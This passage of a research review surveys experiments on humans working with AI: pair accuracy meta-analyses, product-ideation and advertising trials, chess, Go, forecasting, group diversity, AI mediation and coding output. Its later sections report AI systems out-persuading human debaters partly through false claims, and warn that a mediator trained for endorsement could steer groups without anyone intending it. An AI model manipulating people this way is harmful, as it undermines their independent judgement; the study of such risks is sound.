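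Doing better than the person alone is a weak test of a human-machine pair when the machine is more accurate than the person. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that the person could pass it by always following the machine's advice. A doctor who copied the program's answers without looking at the images would match the program's score of 85.

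How much the pair could have achieved depends on whether the partners make the same mistakes, which the three scores do not show. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the program's, both will be wrong on only 4.5 images in 100, and a referee who always picked the right partner would score 95.5. If the doctor misreads every image that the program misreads, the referee could not score above 85. Researchers therefore need the answers to each case, as well as the totals, to tell a badly organised pair from one that could not have beaten its better member.

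### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments. Its search found 5,126 papers, of which it kept the 74 that reported all three scores. These described 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and gave 370 comparisons. The meta-analysis puts the comparisons on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

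Pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair outscored about 74 per cent of people working alone. But pairs did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, the experiments therefore found augmentation but not synergy.

Results varied widely, and the kind of task explains some of the variation. Pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) when deciding between fixed options. When creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, but the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the gain could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, though only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creative work. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work suits pairs because a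 person can supply the idea while the machine fills in the routine parts. Tong summarises the literature as showing positive synergy in content creation, which is a stronger claim than this estimate supports.

Which partner was better alone mattered more. Where people outperformed the AI, as with the bird pictures, the pair beat both by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). Where the AI outperformed people, as with the fake hotel reviews, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71). This makes the advantage of pairing less likely to last, since improving machines would outperform more people.

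Comparing a pair with whichever partner scored higher makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. Suppose the person and the machine each have a true score of 75, but each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 76.7, so a pair whose true score is also 75 will appear, on average, nearly 2 points worse than the better partner. This bias is large only when the partners are closely matched, so it cannot explain much of the loss where the AI was clearly better.

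A more serious limit is that in more than 95 per cent of the pairs, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave each partner a separate part of the task. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. Licklider wanted the partners to divide the work, so most of this evidence concerns a different arrangement from his.

### Generative AI

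Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies, and got much the same result.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against better partner | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
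| Comparisons with the better partner | 370 | 171 |

The newer studies found a larger loss, but the intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so this doesn't show that partnerships are getting worse. The negative result is fairly robust, because removing the eight most unusual experiments shrinks it only to −0.20. However, only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and these may not be typical. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished.

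Pairs again gained most over the person alone when the AI was the stronger partner. Pairs that divided the work also did better, compared with both the person alone and the better partner alone. This is the most encouraging result for Licklider's scheme, but it is exploratory. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ from others in other ways. Gains over the person alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found that explanations had no overall effect.

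*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which often take a year or more to review and publish, so many of its experiments probably used models well behind the best available in 2026. Two of the largest trials of people working with language models took place in 2024, so the same is probably true of them.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues recruited professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real problems from their own business units, whereas experiments often use volunteers on artificial tasks. The working paper reports 776 participants, and the version published in 2026 reports 791 because it includes 15 who did not complete the surveys.

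The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one in commercial work. In a one-day online workshop, each person or pair produced five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts graded the 550 proposals without knowing how the participants had worked.

| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Rise in average quality |
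|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | 6.3 per cent |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 9.6 per cent |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 10.2 per cent |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a human colleague to a person with AI improved average quality by almost nothing, though it may have helped to produce exceptional proposals. About 15 per cent of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 5.8 per cent of people working alone without AI. Pairs with AI also did so more often than pairs without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

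AI also helped people work outside their own field. Technical specialists working alone without AI mostly proposed technical solutions, and commercial specialists proposed commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. The result fits the collective brain theory's suggestion that a machine could make one specialist's knowledge useful to another. But the trial lasted only one day, so it cannot show whether the specialists learned anything from the AI.

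The experiment shows augmentation but cannot test for synergy, because nobody graded proposals written by the AI alone. This matters because many participants took more than three-quarters of the sentences in their proposals from the AI. Some may have steered it skilfully, while others may have added little to what a single well-written prompt would have produced.

Pairs without AI chose the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent for those who used AI. AI users still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that AI may have flattered people's first ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves. If so, a company might do best to let its staff generate ideas with AI and then choose between them without it, but the trial did not test this.

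### Advertisements made with an AI agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested whether an AI agent could take a colleague's place. They randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an advertisement. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI, though about 95 per cent of those who worked with the agent had already guessed correctly.

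People working with an agent produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than people in two-person teams, but the human teams still produced about a third more per team. The agent therefore replaced part of a second person's output, at far less than a person's wage. Other people rated the agent teams' text higher, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and their images slightly lower. The agent teams' texts were also more alike.

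Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Advertisements with better text got slightly more clicks, but those made with agents did about as well as the others overall. Working with agents raised productivity, and the resulting differences in quality had little effect on how the advertisements performed.

The trial had no people or agents working alone, so it measures only the effect of replacing a human colleague with an agent, not augmentation or synergy. People working with an agent sent more messages than those working with a person, more of them about the task, and left more of the writing to their partner. In human-agent teams, a larger share of talk about the task was correlated with better advertisements, while in human teams friendly conversation was correlated with a larger number of advertisements. These are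 only correlations, but they suggest that habits that help people work with each other may be poorly suited to working with machines.

### Why pairs fall short of the better partner

When a person has the final say over a machine's answers, the pair's score is

machine's score + wrong answers the person corrects − right answers the person spoils

In the X-ray example, the doctor might correct 5 of the program's 15 mistakes and wrongly overrule 10 of its 85 correct readings, which leaves 85 + 5 − 10 = 80 correct readings. Vaccaro and colleagues describe both failures in the research they reviewed. Some people relied too much on the machine's suggestions and looked no further, while others distrusted the machine and ignored good advice.

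Telling people to be more sceptical may only replace one error with the other. A doctor who overrules the program more often will correct more of its mistakes but also reject more of its correct readings. She will be more accurate than the program only if she is much more likely to overrule it when it is wrong than when it is right. How much more likely she must be depends on the program's accuracy, as the table shows for a choice between two answers.

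| Machine's accuracy | How many times likelier the person must be to overrule a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 2.3 |
| 85 per cent | 5.7 |
| 95 per cent | 19 |
| 99 per cent | 99 |

The person's job therefore gets harder as the machine improves, even if her own skill stays the same. This is a reason to doubt that the advantage of pairing people with AI will last when people review the machine's answers one by one.

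People can learn which answers to doubt, but experiments have given them little chance to do so. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. If the machine were right 85 per cent of the time, a participant would meet four or five errors in 30 cases and have no way to confirm them. About three sessions in four would contain no errors if it were right 99 per cent of the time.

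Participants were told the right answers in only ten of the studies. Where the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. An explanation may help mainly when people can find out whether it misled them. But none of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies might account for the result. Berger and colleagues reasonably conclude that the literature may underestimate what pairs can do.

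In the few studies with detailed records, people who got useful feedback learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. This would raise the doctor's score from 80 towards 85, but to go beyond 85 she must also learn where the program tends to fail and be able to do better there.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a report, or four hours to check a machine's draft. If the draft is too poor to use, she has to start again and spends 14 hours in total. She saves time on average only if more than 40 per cent of the drafts are usable. She can spend less time checking, but then she relies on the machine more than she should. Dividing the work between person and machine avoids some of the checking and rewriting, because each does only the parts it is better at.

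### Chess

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a form of the game he called advanced chess, in which each player consulted a computer during play. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. With computers calculating tactics for both players, Kasparov lost much of his advantage. Ju and Aral cite later trials in which less skilled workers also gained more from AI than skilled ones did.

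In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to people, computers and teams of both. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs won using three ordinary machines. Kasparov later argued that their method of working with the machines mattered more than a grandmaster's knowledge or a stronger computer. Engelbart had likewise expected the benefit of new tools to depend on how people worked with them.

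Computers could also enter on their own, so the tournament was a rough test of synergy, and a pair won. But it was a single event with few games, and a pair is likely to win when most entrants are pairs.

Engines have since become far stronger than any person. Rating lists put the best engines at least 700 points above the best human player, although the lists for people and engines are not strictly comparable. With a gap of that size, the person would score fewer than 2 points in 100 games. Such a player could still help an engine if she knew of a type of position that it evaluates wrongly, but she would have to accept its moves in almost all other positions.

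There is little clear evidence on whether people still improve on a chess engine's play. Correspondence players are allowed to consult engines and can spend days on a move, and at the highest level nearly all their games now end in draws. This may be because people no longer contribute anything, or because both sides play so well that an improvement can no longer change the result. In either case, the advantage of pairing a person with an engine has become hard to find, as one would expect if Licklider was right that symbiosis is a temporary stage.

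### Go

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge millions of moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play had changed little for decades but rose after strong programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be good.

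This benefit differs from synergy because the players improved at a game they still played without help. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' openings, and the method favours moves that resemble a program's own. Still, the improvement is evidence that a stronger machine can teach people instead of replacing them. Go players may study with a program but not consult it during a match, so they have a strong reason to learn. An office worker who can consult the machine all day has less reason to learn and may lose skill through long use.

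A machine that is better than people on average can still have a serious blind spot. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program without computer help during play. He used a trick that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. People and a machine found this blind spot together, but it took a deliberate search. A reviewer checking ordinary decisions one by one would probably have missed it.

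### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to the work of governments and firms than board games are. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, runs a seasonal tournament called the Metaculus Cup, and an AI system won one in 2026. The win shows that a machine can now compete with skilled human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, though a single win is partly luck and does not show that the system would always beat the best people.

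A person who forecasts less accurately may still be useful if somebody combines the two forecasts by formula. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and machine judgements statistically. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If P is the person's average error, M the machine's, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts, then giving the person's forecast a weight w produces an error of

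wP + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

Suppose P is 0.20 and M is 0.16. A simple average of the two forecasts beats the machine if they typically differ by more than about 28 percentage points. If the machine improves to 0.12, the forecasts must typically differ by more than 40 points. If the formula then gives the person's forecast a weight of one-tenth, a typical difference of 30 points is enough.

The person can therefore still improve the forecast after the machine has become more accurate than she is, as long as she makes different mistakes. But she no longer has the final say over the forecast, since the formula decides how much her opinion counts. This is awkward for the proposal because the method with the best record of producing synergy gives each person less control over the individual answer, though people can still choose the questions and decide what to do with the forecasts.

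### From a single session to an institution

Researchers usually give participants in an experiment a goal, a task and a score, while people in an institution argue about all three. A ministry that uses AI to plan hospitals has to decide whose needs count most before it can judge a plan, and it may wait ten years to find out how the plan worked. Chess and Go are even less like this kind of work, since everyone agrees on the rules and on who has won.

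If most of the gain comes from new habits, as Engelbart thought, a one-day trial will underestimate what people can do with AI, because the habits won't have time to form. A short trial may also overestimate the benefit if people try hard because the tool is new. At Procter & Gamble, most of the paired colleagues hardly knew each other and worked together only once, so the trial could not measure the trust or shared knowledge that a long-standing team might lose if its members worked with AI instead.

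Experiments on single pairs also cannot show what happens when thousands of offices use the same model and share its mistakes. To study that, researchers would have to assign whole organisations to different systems and follow them for years, which is difficult because AI models change so quickly. The Procter & Gamble workshops took place in mid-2024, and by the time the final paper appeared in 2026, AI companies had replaced the model several times.

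## Experiments on groups assisted by machines

When one person follows a machine's bad advice, a colleague may still catch the mistake, but nobody is left to catch it if the whole group follows the same advice. Trials that pair one person with one machine cannot detect this loss, or anything useful a machine might do only for a group, such as helping its members agree. Experiments on groups are therefore a better test of the integration assumption, which holds that when organisations build machines into their work, the gains persist despite the effort of coordination.

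### Measuring a group's intelligence

Engelbart never supplied a test for Collective IQ, but psychologists have since devised one for small groups, modelled on tests for individuals. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and a method called factor analysis can summarise that tendency in a single number. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups show the same tendency.

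In their first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, joint moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18 per cent. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The group's c predicted its result with a correlation of 0.52, while the average intelligence of its members and the intelligence of its cleverest member predicted very little. A second study, of 152 groups, had similar results.

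The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because it mostly reflects a modest correlation between the tasks. With five tasks, the largest factor would account for at least 20 per cent of the variance even if the tasks were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.28 between every pair, it would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42 per cent.

Groups had a higher c when their members took equal turns in conversation and were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test. These are correlations, so they don't show that making a group take equal turns would make it cleverer. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also questions the eyes test, because it can't distinguish between the many people who score close to the maximum.

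Researchers still dispute whether c exists. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected 14 studies and found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. On average, c predicted performance on a later task with a correlation of 0.26, half the correlation originally reported for checkers. The members' average IQ predicted almost nothing, but that estimate came from only five samples. Earlier, larger reviews put the correlation for IQ at 0.28, which would make it about as good a predictor as c.

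Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a single factor of collective intelligence, c. The way a group worked together predicted its c better than its members' skill did. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from the same team. In their own study of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the results better than one, though 29 groups is a small sample for choosing between models. They also cite a review that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several for tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity. If that is right, a ministry or a laboratory, whose work involves tasks of the second kind, may not have a single collective intelligence that a machine could raise.

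Researchers have started to give tasks of this kind to groups that use AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation*, Zhang et al. (2026) gave 24 student groups two tasks, a moral case and a shopping plan, and let only some of the groups use generative AI. Two tasks are too few to measure a general factor. Most experiments with machines use narrower measures, such as the accuracy of a group's average estimate, the variety of its ideas or how much its members agree. A machine can improve one of these while making another worse.

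### Why a group needs different mistakes

Suppose the members of a group each estimate a number, and the group's answer is the average. Then

(group's error)² = average of (individual error)² − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared difference between the estimates and their mean. The equation holds for any set of estimates because each person's error is the group's error plus the difference between that person's estimate and the group's mean. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because differences from a mean add up to zero. A group can therefore improve its answer by making its members' estimates more accurate, or by making them more varied without making them less accurate.

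If two people estimate a true value of 100 as 80 and 120, each is off by 20, but their average is exactly right. If both then accept a machine's advice that the answer is 110, each is off by only 10, but the group's average is now 10 too high. The table adds two other ways of using advice.

| How the two people use advice | Their estimates | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
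|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80 and 120 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Both move halfway to 110 | 95 and 115 | 125 | 100 | 25 |
| Both adopt 110 | 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Two machines give different advice | 90 and 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

People who adopt 110 are individually as accurate as people who follow two different machines. The groups differ only because errors cancel when they are in opposite directions but not when they are shared.

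Shared advice can still help a group if the answer it gives is closer to the truth than the group's original average. If the two people had started at 130 and 150, their average would have been 40 too high, and moving both to 110 would have cut the error to 10.

Larger groups are harder to help in this way. If members' errors are independent and typically about 20, the average of N people's estimates has an expected squared error of 400/N. The average of four people would match the machine's error of 10, and the average of a hundred would typically be off by only 2. If all hundred adopted the machine's answer, the typical member would become more accurate, but the group's error would grow from 2 to 10. Real crowds share some misconceptions, so their averages are less accurate than this and a good machine can help them more. A simple precaution is to collect everyone's estimate before showing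 them the machine's.

### Stories that became more alike

Variety also matters in stories, even though they have no true value to average. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers plot ideas from generative AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss (2026)* reports that the assisted stories were rated more creative but were also significantly more similar to one another.

A similar loss could matter a great deal to a society looking for a cure or a new design, where one success is enough. If ten teams work independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent. If a machine raises each team's chance to 30 per cent but leads them all to the same idea, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 30 per cent. No team would notice this loss from its own results, because its own chance has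 risen.

Other work from 2024 supports this. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* cites a study in which ideas that people generated with ChatGPT were more similar to one another than ideas from people working without it. It also cites three studies in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. Those three studies compared human writing with machine writing, so they may overstate the loss of variety when a person revises a machine's draft.

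Later experiments suggest that the loss of variety depends on how people set up the machine. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation (2025)* extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by prompting the AI to produce 300 story plots using ten different personas. Writers who received these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people without AI, with some evidence of greater variety among writers who saw only one plot. The loss in the original experiment may therefore have come from giving everyone much the same source of ideas.

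A writer who wants a good story has little reason to ask for an unusual persona if the usual plots earn high marks, so whoever runs the service has to arrange the variety. All ten personas also came from AI, and they could share habits that only become obvious across thousands of stories.

Groups may also recover some variety by working together over time. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search (2026)* describes a 2025 experiment by Shiiku and colleagues, who placed people and AI agents in the same network for a creative writing task. The mixed groups performed less well at first but gradually improved, and reached a balance between performance and diversity. A single session in which each writer consults an AI alone would not have revealed this change.

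These results limit Doshi and Hauser's finding but do not overturn it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks (2026)* notes that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of AI agents, tasks and users. Researchers cannot yet predict with much confidence how a new tool will affect variety.

### A machine that mediates

Reaching agreement is often the slowest part of a group's work, and a machine might speed it up. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind and tested with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

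In a typical group, five people each wrote a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The machine then ran a simulated election to decide which drafts to show. Members ranked those drafts and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the members ranked again. A round took about 15 minutes.

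Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

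This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. The machine had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds rather than the several minutes a person needed.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. It rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the measure by 40 points, so the average rise equals one person changing sides in one in five groups. In 75 other groups, members read and rated each other's opinions with no mediator, and agreement did not change.

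Seeing other people's views was therefore not enough to produce convergence, but the machine may not have been essential either. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when members preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may come from having a mediator hear each person privately and then propose something they can all accept, in which case the machine's main contribution is to make this procedure cheaper.

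A mediator could also produce agreement by ignoring the minority. The machine's first statements gave minority opinions about 29 per cent of the weight, which matched their share of the group, and the statements revised after criticism gave them 36 per cent. Even so, participants' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and such knowledge can undo a machine's effect. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which bots were better than people at getting a partner to cooperate, but lost that advantage once the partner learned they were bots.

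Critics have objected more to the idea of deliberation behind the statistics than to the statistics themselves. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Tessler and colleagues concede part of this, since people who never meet can't build relationships or read each other's expressions. The machine also couldn't check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could end up with a well-written statement of it. Their agreement could help them act together, but it wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

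There have been few follow-up experiments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* observes that few researchers have measured how well language models support deliberation, despite much speculation. The case for machine mediation still depends heavily on one system.

### Algorithms in public use

The social network X uses an algorithm to find agreement on a much larger scale. Users can propose short corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts and rate one another's proposals. The algorithm uses past ratings to identify raters who usually disagree, and publishes a note only if people from both sides find it helpful.

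Agreement between opponents may make a correction more credible, but a misleading post can keep spreading until enough raters on both sides have approved a note. Comparing posts with and without notes could misstate the benefit, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Assigning notes at random would give a more reliable estimate.

An algorithm can also change how a group combines its choices without changing its members' opinions. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, cite the Swiss city of Aarau, which adopted a fairer voting method. They report that such methods produce more winners and represent more voters. Pournaras promotes these methods, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

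### When the mediator can persuade

AI systems can also change people's opinions when they are set up to do so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

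| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

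The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing when a partner had made things up.

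In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by more than three times as much as canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity did.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but a machine that people consult every week could keep renewing its influence. The people in these experiments were also strangers communicating by text, and people might resist a machine more when friends or colleagues are advising them.

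A mediator has unusual influence for something that is supposed to be neutral, because it receives everyone's private opinion and writes the one text that all of them read. Tessler and colleagues trained theirs to maximise endorsement, which a statement can win either by better reflecting what people already think or by changing their minds. The score does not distinguish between the two, so training for a higher score could teach the mediator to persuade people even if nobody intended it.

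Tessler and colleagues ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, for example, whereas views on Brexit did not change. The researchers interpreted this as people reaching similar conclusions through free discussion, but every group had the same mediator, which could have pushed them all the same way.

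Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the mediator's statements leaned that way, and found no clear link. This is reassuring about an obvious slant, but the test would not detect a statement that took a middle position while making one side's reasons sound better. The comparison with Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders is also limited, because a mediator writes a few short statements and does not argue with anyone for a quarter of an hour.

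Even a small bias would matter if many groups used the same mediator. Suppose a thousand human mediators each push their group by about 5 points, some one way and some the other. These pushes largely cancel, so the average across the country is likely to be less than half a point. A single machine that pushes every group 1 point in the same direction has more effect on the national result, although each group has a fairer mediator than before. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and a supplier of mediators would be in a similar situation.

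Researchers could test for steering by randomly assigning groups to mediators built on different models, then checking whether the groups reach different positions. Organisers could limit the length of statements, since the amount of text seems to drive persuasion, and record members' opinions before the machine produces anything.

### Which designs help, and at what size

Members of the mediated groups wrote down their own opinions before the machine combined them, and those groups became less divided. The clearest loss of variety came when writers received similar ideas before they had written anything, and varied personas largely removed that loss. These results only suggest that it matters whether people write before or after the machine contributes, because the tasks differed and none of the experiments varied the order alone. Mediation raised agreement and the personas protected variety,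 which are different measures of success, and neither experiment tested whether a group made better decisions.

Tessler and colleagues tested mediation on groups of five at most. They suggest that it could work for hundreds, since a newer model could process a thousand opinions at once. The model probably could, but members would find it harder to check whether its statement was fair. Opinions in the study averaged 65 words, so someone in a group of five could read the other four in about a minute and compare them with the statement. A thousand opinions would total 65,000 words and take more than four hours to read. Only the machine would have processed them all, and a statement of about 126 words would have to leave out most of what people wrote.

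Members could share the checking. Each of the thousand could read 20 opinions picked at random, which would take about five minutes. A view held by 5 per cent of the group would appear in about 64 per cent of those samples, so about 640 people could notice if the statement had left it out. They would need a way to object, and somebody other than the machine would have to count the objections.

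## What AI has done to output in firms and research

AI now helps people write code and papers faster than their colleagues in software firms and at scientific journals can review them. A similar problem arises when a machine summarises a thousand opinions in seconds and people need hours to read them and check the summary. Records of coding and research are a good test of the conversion assumption because they follow real projects past the first step and show how much of the extra activity ends in finished results.

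Programmers leave the most detailed records. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main program. The team later packages the program as a numbered release for people to install. Researchers can count commits, pull requests and releases for thousands of developers and see at which step a gain from AI shrinks.

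### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

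That ratio doesn't measure AI's contribution. Developers who adopted AI early were far more productive than the others even before they used it, so comparing users with non-users would overstate AI's effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's output with her own earlier output, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after she starts using AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, her output has risen by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2. The method then attributes a factor of 1.25 (1.5 ÷ 1.2) to AI.

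The preferred estimate of He and colleagues is that AI had increased pull requests per developer by 46 per cent by April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up as they used it more. The later gain is harder to interpret, because developers may use AI more when they have more work to do. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain at 14 to 18 per cent, and neither estimate was clearly above zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The evidence that AI raised output is therefore stronger than the evidence on the size of the increase.

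Engineers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to raise their counts, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the additional code is not necessarily useful. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased faster than those that added features, and the records do not show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

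The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022, but only 12 per cent in older ones, where the true gain could have been zero. This may help explain an earlier randomised trial, cited by He and colleagues, in which experienced open-source developers working on mature projects were 19 per cent slower with early-2025 AI tools. A bank or a tax office with decades-old software might gain much less than this company. The company also put no limit on what its developers spent on AI. Spending on one of the tools rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from less than $2 per pull request to about $19.

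AI companies report larger effects on their own work. Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive, which would be a gain of 300 per cent, compared with the 46 per cent that He and colleagues measured from records. But the staff were judging their own productivity, and their employer sells the tool. OpenAI's figures on its internal AI coding are also self-reported, and they measure the computing power used, not the output.

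### What happened to review

Pull requests at the company studied by He and colleagues rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company relied increasingly on automated review, and more changes went through without human review. The table shows estimates of how the number of pull requests of each kind changed, based on the reported shares and the rise in the total.

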